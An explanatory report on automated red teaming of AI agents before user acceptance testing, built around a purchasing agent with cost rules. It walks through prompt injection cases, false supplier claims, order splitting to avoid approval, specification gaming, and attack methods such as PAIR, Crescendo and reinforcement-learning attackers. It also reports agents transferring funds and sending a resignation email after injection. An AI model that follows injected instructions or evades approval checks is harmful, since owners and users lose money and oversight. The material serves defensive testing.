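# Automated Red Teaming of AI Agents Before User Acceptance Testing

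## Agents, red teaming and user acceptance testing

Automated red teaming of AI agents means using one AI agent to attack another on behalf of the organisation that owns the target. The aim is to learn how the target fails before an outsider does, or before staff come to depend on it. These attacks can take place just before user acceptance testing, in which the people who will use a system check that it does what they need. Agents that spend money are an obvious target. For example, an agent may be told to choose the cheapest permitted supplier, and a supplier who can manipulate how it applies that rule gets the order.

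### What an agent is and how it fails

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as databases, payment systems or email. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying agents, states that there is no consensus on the exact definition. There is more agreement on an agent's usual components.

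In an agent that buys office equipment, the model is the language model that reads each request and works out the next step. The instructions set out the job and the rules, such as comparing at least three quotes and choosing the cheapest that meets the specification. They are usually a block of text, called the system prompt, that the developer places before every conversation. The memory holds information the model can look up later, such as last year's orders. The tools connect the agent to other software, so that it can search a catalogue, email a supplier or place an order. IMDA adds controls (limits on what the agent may see or do, and points where a human must approve) and a log of the agent's actions.

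A chatbot with the same model but no tools can do harm only if somebody acts on its text, whereas the purchasing agent places the order itself. IMDA therefore describes agent failures as actions. These include mistakes, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date; actions that exceed the agent's authority, such as skipping a required approval; biased choice of vendors in procurement; data leaks; and damage to connected systems. An error at one step can also affect later steps. For example, if an agent invents an inventory figure, later steps may order too much or too little stock.

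How much harm an agent can do depends on two properties that IMDA distinguishes. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which its tools and permissions determine. Its autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own route to the goal. A highly autonomous agent with one read-only tool may behave oddly, but it cannot buy anything. An agent's final reply is poor evidence of what it did. The purchasing agent can report that it chose the cheapest laptop while the order system shows a more expensive one, so IMDA advises testing the entire workflow, including tool calls.

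### Red teaming and its neighbours

Red teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before others do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes the purpose as adopting an adversarial mindset to identify weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) also include repair in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, where the red team probes a language model for harmful outputs and the developer then updates the model to avoid them.

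Functional testing checks that the system does what it should. A functional test of the purchasing agent supplies three honest quotes and checks that the agent orders the cheapest one that meets the specification. A red teamer also supplies quotes, but writes one of them as a dishonest supplier would, and rewrites it if it doesn't fool the agent.

Benchmarking gives many systems the same fixed set of tasks so that their scores can be compared. The tasks don't change in response to a system's answers, whereas a red teamer follows up any weakness that appears. Penetration testing, which comes from computer security, is an authorised attempt to break into networks, servers or accounts, usually through faults in software or configuration. An agent can fail red teaming even when all of these are secure, because an attacker who can talk the agent into misusing its existing access doesn't need a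 stolen password.

The boundaries between types of testing are less clear in real projects. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent system at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, because employees might be able to get data outside their access rights. Knovel drew up a grid of seven user accounts against four data domains, which is ordinary functional testing of an access rule. The testers then red-teamed the system by logging in to restricted accounts and holding long conversations that moved gradually towards forbidden data. As part of the red teaming, they also gave the system partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

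In automated red teaming, software does some or all of the work of devising and carrying out attacks, which people do themselves in manual red teaming. A simple version replays a list of known attacks. The most elaborate version uses a red-team agent, an AI agent that plans, runs and revises attacks on the target.

Early studies of both approaches appeared in 2022, with targets that could only talk. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to attack another, and trained attacking models by reinforcement learning with a classifier to predict the reward. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who ran the other study, report that this method built on an existing set of human attack dialogues and found offensive talk about particular groups, personal information and leaked training data. Their own study used 324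 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks in open-ended chats and rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the dataset reflects the habits of a small group. The team found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three types of model showed no such trend.

### Prompt injection

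An agent that reads outside material is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that the model processes. In *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training*, Du (2025) traces the problem to the model's inability to tell legitimate instructions from injected ones, both of which reach it as text.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the agent instructions in conversation, as when a customer tells a refund agent to ignore its refund limit. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as a supplier's quote or a web page, and may never talk to the agent.

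IMDA gives an example from a joint trial in which Google and several Singapore government bodies tested a computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser much as a person does. One of the agent's tasks was to safety-test other organisations' chatbots, so it had to read whatever they replied. The testers therefore examined how the agent would respond to a malicious chatbot that put harmful instructions in its replies. In some instances, the agent followed the instructions and visited arbitrary web addresses.

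The term "injection" does not cover every hostile document. A price quote with a deliberately false delivery date does not qualify because it contains no instruction, though it may harm the buyer just as much.

### Where user acceptance testing sits

The vocabulary for ordinary software comes from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for its foundation certificate, describes five levels of testing. For the purchasing agent they might run as follows:

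- Component testing, or unit testing, checks one piece in isolation, such as the code that converts currencies.
- Component integration testing checks that the pieces work together, for instance that the catalogue search passes the right prices to the comparison step.
- System testing covers the whole run from request to order.
- System integration testing checks the links to outside systems, such as a supplier's ordering site.
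- Acceptance testing asks whether the system meets the users' business needs and is ready for deployment.

In sequential projects, the exit criteria of one level often form part of the entry criteria for the next.

Acceptance testing takes several forms. Some check compliance with contract terms or regulations, and another checks that the operations team can run the system. In user acceptance testing (UAT), the intended users or the business owner check the system against acceptance criteria before release to confirm that it does what they need. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines these criteria as the exit criteria a system must satisfy for a user, customer or other authorised entity to accept it. ISTQB's separate volume on acceptance testing, the *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019), calls for each criterion to be a measurable statement that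 is either true or false.

Agents don't fit this scheme well, because the same request can lead to the right order nine times and the wrong one the tenth. The statement "The agent orders the cheapest laptop that meets the specification" is therefore neither true nor false of the system until someone sets the number of runs and the number of failures the business will tolerate. IMDA recommends running tests many times, and with small variations, because agent behaviour varies.

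A second gap is that users in UAT mostly bring the work they expect to do, and few will think to act as a dishonest supplier. ISTQB defines an "abuse case" as a use case in which actors with malicious intent harm the system or other actors. Red teaming before UAT is one way to supply these missing cases.

### Counting successful attacks

Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach a stated goal. The definition doesn't specify what counts as an attempt or who decides whether one succeeded, and both can greatly affect the rate.

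Suppose a red-team agent attacks the purchasing agent in four scenarios, each with its own goal. It opens five sessions per scenario, a session being one run of the target from a clean start, and makes five attempts in every session. An invented log might look like this:

| Scenario | Sessions | Attempts | Successful attempts | Sessions with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in a supplier's quote | 5 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
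| Instruction hidden in a quote | 5 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Requester claims a manager's approval | 5 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Request to skip the price comparison | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 7 | 5 |

Seven of 100 attempts succeeded, a rate of 7% per attempt. Five of 20 sessions contained at least one success, a rate of 25% per session. At least one attempt succeeded in three of the four scenarios, or 75%. All three figures are correct, so a vendor could choose to report the lowest and a critic the highest.

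The attack success rate per attempt gives some indication of how much work an attacker must put in. The rate per session shows how often a visitor with five tries gets through, and the rate per scenario shows how many of the listed attack goals can be reached at all. The rates per session and per scenario also rise as the tester makes more attempts. If tries are independent, an attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 22% chance of working at least once in 25 tries and a 98% chance in 392.

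The figure of 392 comes from a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. But as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, its own method drew 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the rival drew only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88%, under a somewhat different judge. Llama 2 is an old model now, but the effect carries over to newer ones because each extra try is another chance to succeed.

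The judge, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded, adds errors of its own. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and miscounts 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The two systems are equally weak but look different, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

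Agents make part of this easier because many of their failures leave a record. A short program can compare the order placed with the order the rules required. IMDA mentions deterministic tests of this kind for structured tool calls, with a model or a human assessing free-text reasoning. The choice of attacks still matters. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that a banking chatbot must be tested with attacks about banking for the success rate to be meaningful, and that a success rate is specific to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible.

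These difficulties don't affect the simplest use of red teaming, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". One verified log entry in which the purchasing agent buys the more expensive laptop because of a false claim shows that the weakness exists, however many attacks were tried. A log with no successful attacks is much harder to interpret, because the target may be secure or the attacker may be weak.

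No published study appears to have used a red-team agent to test an agent with cost-saving rules just before user acceptance testing. The evidence has to come from related work on purchasing and customer-service agents, model routers (components that send each request to a cheaper or a more expensive model) and red-teaming competitions. Given this evidence, what can such a test establish about whether an agent is fit for release, and what can it not establish?

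## What cost-optimisation logic is and what counts as defeating it

Cost-optimisation logic is the rules, prompts and code that make an agent choose the cheapest permitted option or keep its own running costs down. Rules about the organisation's money may require the agent to buy from the cheapest approved supplier, keep refunds and discounts under set limits, or get a manager's approval for large orders. Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, so an agent costs more to run when it reads and writes more. To keep these costs down, operators may use a model router, give the agent a token budget or limit the number of steps it can take.

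A running-cost rule can be advisory or a hard stop. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget, where the model sees a running countdown of its tokens and uses it to finish in an orderly way. Developers who build agents with Anthropic's software can also set hard caps on the number of turns and on spending. On its hosted platform, Anthropic pauses a session that reaches its spending cap but lets the request in progress finish, so the bill can slightly exceed the cap.

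Some agents come under both kinds of rule. *APEX* (2026), for example, studies agents that pay for access to outside software as they work, under a daily cap that a program enforces. In its experiments, the cap cut total spending by 27.3%, but it blocked requests that would have exceeded the budget, so only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The two kinds of rule can also conflict. A purchasing agent close to its token budget might save pennies on the model by reading two quotes instead of three, and then overpay for the order by hundreds of pounds.

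### The parts of a spending rule

Most spending rules amount to minimising cost subject to constraints. Let x be an option open to the agent, such as an order with a particular supplier, and let c(x) be its total cost. Let P be the set of permitted options. The agent should choose x*, where

x* = the option in P with the lowest c(x)

If the purchasing agent needs 1,000 units from an approved supplier within seven days, P contains every order for 1,000 units from an approved supplier who can deliver in time. Similarly, a refund agent should settle each claim at the lowest cost that gives the customer what the company owes, without exceeding its cap.

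Many policies also include required steps, such as comparing three quotes or getting human approval for orders above £10,000. These steps govern how the agent arrives at an order, whereas constraints apply to the order itself. The same order can appear in the company's records whether or not a manager approved it.

Each part can sit in the prompt, in the code of the tool that places orders, or in a system outside the agent altogether:

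| Part of the rule | In the prompt | In tool code | In an external system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: lowest total cost | An instruction to choose the cheapest valid quote | The ordering tool ranks the valid quotes by cost | A sourcing system awards the order to the lowest valid bid |
| Constraint: approved supplier | A list of suppliers in the instructions | The ordering tool rejects any supplier not on the list | The finance system pays only registered suppliers |
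| Constraint: delivery in seven days | An instruction to ignore slower quotes | The tool compares the quoted date with the deadline | A logistics system confirms the date |
| Required step: approval above £10,000 | An instruction to ask a manager | The tool holds the order until a manager approves it | The payment system requires a second signature |

Published designs put these parts in different places. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the model itself reasons over a set of rules before acting. In one scenario, it sends a $45,000 order to a manager because the order exceeds a $10,000 threshold. In *Provable Compliance* (2026), a separate layer checks a procurement agent's payments against limits of $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month before any money moves. The supermarket purchasing agent in *Flowr* (2026) drafts orders by weighing price against delivery times and minimum quantities,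 and a person then reviews them.

A company can therefore learn little about the finished system by testing the model alone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) lists the controls around production purchasing systems, including approval layers, cost-verification databases and human sign-off, but leaves them out to measure how well the models bargain. That makes sense for studying bargaining, but a company about to accept an agent needs to test it with the controls in place.

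### Manipulation and bypass in one purchase

Three approved suppliers quote for the 1,000 units, at £9.10, £9.40 and £11.20 a unit. All three can deliver within seven days, so all three quotes are valid. The right order costs £9,100 and needs no approval.

The most expensive supplier falsely claims in its quote that neither rival can deliver in time. The agent believes it, rejects both rivals and chooses the £11.20 quote, the only one left. This is manipulation, which means changing what an agent believes or aims at so that it makes a worse choice while still following its rules. The agent applied its rule of choosing the cheapest valid quote, but it was wrong about which quotes were valid.

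The order now comes to £11,200 and needs a manager's approval. The agent splits it into two orders of £5,600, each below the approval threshold, so no manager reviews the purchase. A manager might well have asked why the agent had turned down two cheaper quotes. Splitting the order is an example of bypass, which means getting an agent to act without a required rule or check being applied.

The check ran once on each order and gave the correct answer both times. If the policy concerns single orders, the check was not defeated and the agent has found a gap in the policy. If the £10,000 limit applies to the whole purchase, the agent has avoided the approval that the policy requires. The tester needs to settle which is meant before the test, because the order log alone won't show it.

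*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains why checks on single steps miss this. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day without approval. It makes three $90 purchases in a day, each of which passes its own check, but together they come to $270. A more accurate check on each purchase wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't look at the total. The fix is to add a check on the running total. The example needs no attacker, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often agents do this.

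A running total is only useful if it covers the right orders. Kurady and colleagues note that aliases or multiple accounts can prevent a system from adding up related spending. Running-cost rules have a similar weakness. According to Docker's documentation for its agent software, budget counters reset to zero after a restart, even when the agent resumes an old conversation. The size of the limit also matters. Under the limits in *Provable Compliance*, five payments of $5,000 fit into one month, so the monthly limit caps the loss from splitting payments but doesn't prevent the splitting.

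Human buyers also avoid thresholds, and splitting orders is only one way they do it. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines public purchases in Colombia that bunch just below the threshold for a tender. It found some splitting, but this explained little of the bunching. Of the bunched contracts, 48.9% later received additions to their value, compared with 44.1% of contracts just above the threshold, and an addition of more than a few percent takes a bunched contract over the threshold. Kurady and colleagues use the term "threshold laundering" for the corresponding failure in an agent workflow, where the check runs correctly but a later step raises the amount without a second check. A tester who tries only split orders would miss an agent that gets a £9,900 order through the check and then increases the quantity.

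### Excess cost and why it is not enough

Excess cost measures how much worse the agent's choice was than the best one available to it:

excess cost = c(chosen option) − c(x*)

Both costs, and the set P from which x* comes, must be based on true information. In the example, the excess cost is £11,200 − £9,100 = £2,100, or 23% of the best permitted cost. If the tester instead relied on the agent's belief that the two rivals had dropped out, the excess cost would be zero. This mistake is easy to avoid in a test because the tester writes the quotes and knows which claims are false. In live use, the company may not discover the false claims for months, if at all.

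*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure for travel-planning agents, the "cost gap", which is the difference in cost between the tools an agent used and the cheapest sequence that would have done the job. Such a measure gives the size of a failure in money, whereas an attack success rate counts a £20 loss and a £2,000 loss alike.

But excess cost alone isn't a sufficient test. Suppose an attacker persuades the agent to buy 1,000 parts from an unapproved supplier at £8.70 each. The excess cost is £8,700 − £9,100 = −£400, which appears to beat the best possible result because the agent chose an option outside P. The parts may be counterfeit or may never arrive.

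A test has to check cost, constraints and required steps separately. Here are some ways the purchase could end, assuming that the policy applies the approval limit to the whole purchase and requires a comparison of three quotes:

| What the agent does | Excess cost | Constraints | Required steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at £9.10 after comparing all quotes | £0 | Met | Followed |
| Buys at £11.20 because of the false claim, with a manager's approval | £2,100 | Met | Followed |
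| Buys at £11.20 because of the false claim, in two orders | £2,100 | Met | Approval missing |
| Buys at £8.70 from an unapproved supplier | −£400 | Broken | Followed |
| Buys at £9.10 without opening the other quotes | £0 | Met | Comparison missing |

Only the first row is a pass. The second would still pass any audit that checked only for a signature. In the last row the agent was lucky, and its failure would have shown with a different set of quotes.

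Some shopping benchmarks already separate checks in this way. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) gives agents a shopping request, a budget and five or six coupons. It checks separately whether the coupon combination is legal, whether it is the best one for the basket, and whether the final price fits the budget. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market and scores the agent's choice, the evidence behind it and the agent's authority to act. Of the 861 runs across ten models that fell short of full marks, 99 left the market in the same state as a fully correct run of the same task, so a check of the final state alone could have missed the error.

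Total profit can hide weaknesses too. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran simulated online shops for a year, during which roughly a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud, so a company choosing by profit alone would have picked one of the agents most exposed to dishonest suppliers.

### Cases that strain the definitions

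Honest hard bargaining can look like a successful attack if the tester chooses the wrong baseline. In an example from *Agentic Commerce World*, a buyer's agent will pay up to $100 for a grinder and a seller's agent will accept no less than $90. Neither knows the other's limit, and they settle at $95. Measured against the seller's secret minimum, the buyer's excess cost is $5, even though nobody deceived its agent. The sensible baseline is the offers available to the buyer, so that a seller who refuses to go lower causes no excess cost. This baseline won't detect an agent that bargains badly, but that is a matter for functional testing.

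In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) instead train an opponent to make as much profit as it can from the target agent by any valid move, including aggressive bargaining. This method doesn't need a judge to label each tactic, but profit alone doesn't distinguish bargaining from deceit. Profit can still reveal a serious failure. In one of their games, two players divide 100 units and each has costs of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 to share. Against one target, the opponent averaged a surplus of 65, which means the target lost 25 on average. The target could have walked away with zero, so hard bargaining shouldn't get a competent agent to accept such a loss.

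A true but selective sales pitch is harder to classify. Suppose the £11.20 supplier truthfully describes its excellent delivery record and doesn't mention price. If the agent still buys at £9.10, the pitch hasn't changed its choice. If it pays £11.20 although all three suppliers meet the deadline, the excess cost is £2,100 and the pitch counts as manipulation, because the definition depends on the effect on the agent's choice and doesn't require a lie. Ordinary salesmanship can therefore count as an attack, which some people will find odd, but the acceptance decision is about the agent and not the supplier's conduct. The test record should note that the claims were true, because this failure needs a different remedy. A fact-check would catch the false claim about the rivals but would find nothing wrong with this pitch.

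If the agent misreads a figure and orders at £9.40, the company loses £300 through an ordinary arithmetic error, without anyone trying to influence the agent. Such mistakes may be common. *CostBench* tested ten models with no attacker. The best, GPT-5, exactly matched the cheapest plan in fewer than 75% of the hardest tasks with fixed costs, and in about 35% of tasks when costs changed partway through. Newer models may well do better, but a tester should also run each scenario with honest quotes. If the agent picks the wrong supplier in three of 20 honest runs and nine of 20 runs with the false claim, the attack accounts for roughly six of the nine errors. The comparison also helps when suppliers quote in odd pack sizes to cause errors, which is manipulation even though the result looks like bad arithmetic.

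Urgency can make the most expensive quote the right one. If a machine has broken down and the company needs parts within two days, and only the £11.20 supplier can deliver by then, P contains one option and the excess cost is zero. The purchase still needs approval unless the policy has an emergency clause. It can be hard to tell whether the urgency is real. The agent is right to follow a new deadline set by someone with the authority to change it. If it acts on a mere claim by a supplier or an unauthorised employee that the deadline has changed, it has let someone without that authority change its constraints.

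Such claims are easier to believe because deadlines often go unrecorded. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model purchasing agents that lack a requirement such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Each agent can search earlier orders for it or ask a busy manager. An attacker could act as a third source by supplying the missing deadline.

Finally, an agent may exploit a badly written cost target even without an attacker, which AI researchers call specification gaming. Suppose the prompt asks for the lowest price per unit, and a supplier offers £8.90 a unit on orders of 2,000. The agent follows its instructions exactly and spends £17,800 when the company needed only £9,100 worth of parts. Excess cost reveals the failure only if the tester calculates it from what the company needs rather than from the prompt's wording. An agent may also split an order on its own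 initiative because waiting for approval would miss the deadline. The missing approval is as serious as it would be after an attack, but the fix is to change the instructions or the approval process, so the tester should record the cause separately.

### Rules in prompts and rules in code

A rule in a prompt is a request to the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever a rule is concrete enough for a program to enforce. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) argues for moving rules out of the model's context because an attacker can't talk a program into ignoring them. Its design also blocks the agent's actions by default if the checking program fails.

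*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests a system that turns a written policy into a gate, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The test used a benchmark of simulated airline customer service and an agent whose prompt contained the full policy. Without the gate, 66.3% of the agent's calls that changed something, such as a booking, broke the policy, or 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the rule about customer confirmation. With the gate, 2.6% did. The agent ran on a fairly small open model with 26 billion parameters. A second, larger model broke the policy in 86.9% of such calls without the gate and 7.1% with it, though other large models may follow their prompts better.

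Yu and colleagues also attacked a simulated banking agent with indirect prompt injection. Without a defence, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded. Repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced this to 31.9%. With the gate, no attacks succeeded, although the agent could still be fooled. In 183 of the gated test cases, it tried to make a call with the attacker's account or password, and the gate refused every time.

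The gate allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, as the policy prescribed, and this limit matters a great deal for cost rules. In eight of 288 cases, the injected instructions led the agent to send money to one of these known payees. With the second model, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and moved $41,250. Four payments of $10,000 made up $40,000 of that, during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The gate stopped the same kind of split payment to an unknown account, but only because of the recipient.

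The purchasing example has the same problem, because an ordering tool that checks the approved list will accept the £11.20 supplier, who is on it. Code that blocks forbidden calls can't stop a permitted call that the agent makes because of false data. IMDA describes a similar arrangement for a payroll agent, in which the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer before each monthly run and secure hardware outside the model blocks anything above it. A false expense claim small enough to fit within the limits could still pass.

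Code can catch some manipulation if it reads the original records. The false claim in the example was about rival suppliers, so the ordering tool could have checked it against the delivery dates in their quotes. It could not catch a supplier lying about its own stock, because no record inside the company contradicts the lie. The check also depends on how it gets its data. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a language model fills in the values that the verified code then tests. If a purchasing system worked this way and the model took a false delivery time from a dishonest quote, the code would correctly apply the seven-day delivery rule to the false number.

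Some rules are also hard to write as code. IMDA recommends system-level rules for higher-risk actions but accepts that model-based safeguards can work better where fixed rules can't define the risk. The approval threshold is easy to program, unlike a check on whether an employee's reason for an urgent purchase is convincing.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that coded rules can also be wrong, even though they always give the same answer, and that they need tests of their own. When Yu and colleagues had a language model draft rules from the airline policy, only 10 of the 79 candidates passed their checks and a vote across repeated drafts. One early rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication. Even the finished banking gate refused an honest payment because the payee's account number appeared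 only in the bill. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, but there were only 16 different tasks, so the gap could be chance. A tester therefore needs to put honest orders through the coded rules too, because a gate that refused every order would have an attack success rate of zero.

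## How a red-team agent works

A red-team agent uses trial and error to find which false claims the purchasing agent will accept. It attacks a test copy of the agent, examines what the copy did, changes the attack and tries again. Trial and error is needed because nobody can tell which claims will work from reading the purchasing agent's rules.

### The attack loop

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, reduce the process to four steps: propose an attack, evaluate it against the target, score the result and refine. With profiling and storage added, the loop looks like this:

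```
profile = study(target)          # tools, rules, outside text it reads
for goal in choose_goals(profile):
    attack = generate(goal, profile, store)
    while attempts remain:
        reset(test_environment)
        log = run(target, attack)
        score = judge(goal, log)
        store.add(goal, attack, log, score)
        if score is a success: break
        attack = revise(attack, log, score)
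```

A goal consists of a bad outcome, such as an order going to anyone but the cheapest valid supplier, and a test for that outcome. The test environment has dummy suppliers, payments and email, so a successful attack doesn't spend real money. The tester resets the environment before each attempt so that orders left over from one attempt don't affect the next. Some attacks rely on what earlier steps leave behind, such as a false record planted in the agent's memory to influence a later purchase, so for these the tester resets the environment only between whole sequences. The store keeps failed attacks too, since the tester can learn about the target from them, and the tester can replay the successful ones after a fix.

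The red-team agent should be able to change only what a real attacker could change. OpenAI sets such limits for GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. The model may alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the limits (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., *GPT-Red*, 2026). Without such limits, a red-team agent playing one supplier could win the order by raising the prices in its rivals' quotes, and the company would learn nothing about its purchasing agent.

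Suppose the red-team agent plays the £11.20 supplier from the earlier example. It can edit only its own quote, and its goal is to win the order for 1,000 units.

In round one, the red-team agent tries an indirect prompt injection by hiding an instruction to choose this supplier in the quote. The target ignores the instruction and orders at £9.10, so the excess cost is zero. But the log shows that before comparing prices, the target discards any supplier it predicts will miss the seven-day deadline.

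In round two, the red-team agent removes the instruction and falsely claims that the cheapest rival can't deliver in time. The target acts on this claim and orders from the other rival at £9.40, for an excess cost of £300. The attack still fails because the order goes to a rival, but the log shows that the target never checked the claim against the cheapest rival's quote.

In round three, the red-team agent extends the claim to both rivals, and the target chooses the £11.20 quote, as in the earlier example. This time, the ordering tool holds the order for a manager's approval. The judge records that the attack manipulated the target but did not bypass the approval. The red-team agent stores the attack and can try to get round the approval next.

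A judge that recorded only success or failure would have given the first two rounds the same score. The £300 showed that the second attack was closer to succeeding, and the log showed why. A real supplier would learn only that it had lost the order, so it might need many more attempts to make the same progress. A company will usually want to test against the better-informed attacker, but it shouldn't treat three attempts as an estimate of how many a dishonest supplier would need.

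### Why profiling matters

The attack in round two depended on knowing about the deadline rule. A red-team agent that starts with a profile can try such an attack immediately, while one without a profile may use all its attempts on things the target was unlikely to do.

Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) compares a generic test with a tailored test of the same financial agent. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sells the tailored test and built the agent. The agent could verify users, check balances, withdraw funds and run database queries. A scan with a standard attack library gave it a risk score of 11 out of 100. None of the attempts to get harmful content succeeded, but about 20% of the prompt injections did, and the agent revealed its system prompt every time. The library contained no attacks aimed at the withdrawal tool.

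The tailored scan gave a score of 71. A profiling agent first questioned the target in ordinary conversation. It learned the target's four tools and database layout, that its content filter blocked exactly three keywords, and that it would run users' database queries unchanged. A second agent then built attacks around these facts. One attack used role play to present a fictional authorisation for moving money. On the fifth attempt, the target reported moving $440,000 across 88 wallets, and the logs showed that it had changed wallet balances.

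The two scores don't show how much of the difference came from profiling, because Palo Alto Networks also credits "persistent adaptive attempts". A fairer comparison would give an attacker without a profile the same number of tries. The result also comes from a single agent with weak protections. The logs are better evidence than the scores because they show that an attacker could get an agent with a "low" risk rating to move other people's money.

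An organisation testing its own agent can give the red-team agent the tool list and spending policy, so that it needs fewer attempts. It is still worth testing separately what the agent under test reveals when a stranger questions it, because a supplier who learns of the £10,000 approval threshold, for example, can price an offer just below it.

The next step is to turn the profile into a list of goals. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's intended use, what it can do, where an attack can enter and the worst outcome that could follow. For the purchasing agent, this approach rules out most of a standard jailbreak library. It identifies supplier quotes as a way in, and overpayment or an order from an unapproved supplier as outcomes worth testing.

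### How the search for attacks works

*Red-Bandit* puts the task in mathematical form. *Red-Bandit* (2025) defines automated red teaming as a search for the prompt p* that gets the highest score:

p* = the prompt p with the highest r(T(p))

Here T(p) is the target's response, and r is the score that a rule, a classifier or a person gives it. For the purchasing agent, p could be a supplier's quote, T(p) the log of the purchase and r the excess cost. Search methods can't try every possible quote, and they differ mainly in how they choose the next one.

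The simplest method runs a fixed library of known attacks. It needs no attacking model and little preparation. It also runs the same attacks each time, which helps a company check whether a new version of an agent is worse than the last. But a library written for chatbots won't contain attacks such as a false claim about a rival's delivery date, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can make an agent look more robust than it is.

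In iterative refinement, an attacker model rewrites a failed attack based on the target's response. An early example is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. Dheekonda and colleagues describe PAIR as needing only the target's responses, not access to its internal workings. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extended this approach by exploring several branches of rewrites and dropping the unpromising ones. Another method, Crescendo, begins with harmless requests and escalates over a conversation.

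Refinement requires repeated access to the target, as well as an attacker model that will write attacks. Many established models refuse, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), so testers spend time finding one that will.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the feedback helps the attacker. Their attacker model tried to get a GPT-5-series model to break a higher-priority instruction, such as one from its developer. It either made each attempt independently or saw the result of each attempt before making the next. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded on more tasks when it had feedback, and the advantage was clearest when it had many queries.

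Refinement can settle on one kind of attack that works and miss the rest. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) addresses this with quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack found in each of many categories. For the purchasing agent, a tester could set up a grid with four entry points (quotes, emails, web pages and staff requests) and three targets (the price comparison, the supplier list and the approval step). The search would then look for the best attack in each of the 12 cells. This takes more attempts, and somebody has to choose sensible categories, but the grid makes it obvious that 50 versions of the false delivery claim are one finding.

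Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The model attempts many attacks, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a lot of computing power, many test environments and an automated judge.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained in this way. The attacker targets the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on web pages for the user. It proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because these attacks can take many steps, with no sign of success until the end.

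In one attack, a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies its human red-teaming campaign had not, but gives no success rates. The attacker could also see the model's full reasoning, which most testers can't because OpenAI doesn't show it to outside users.

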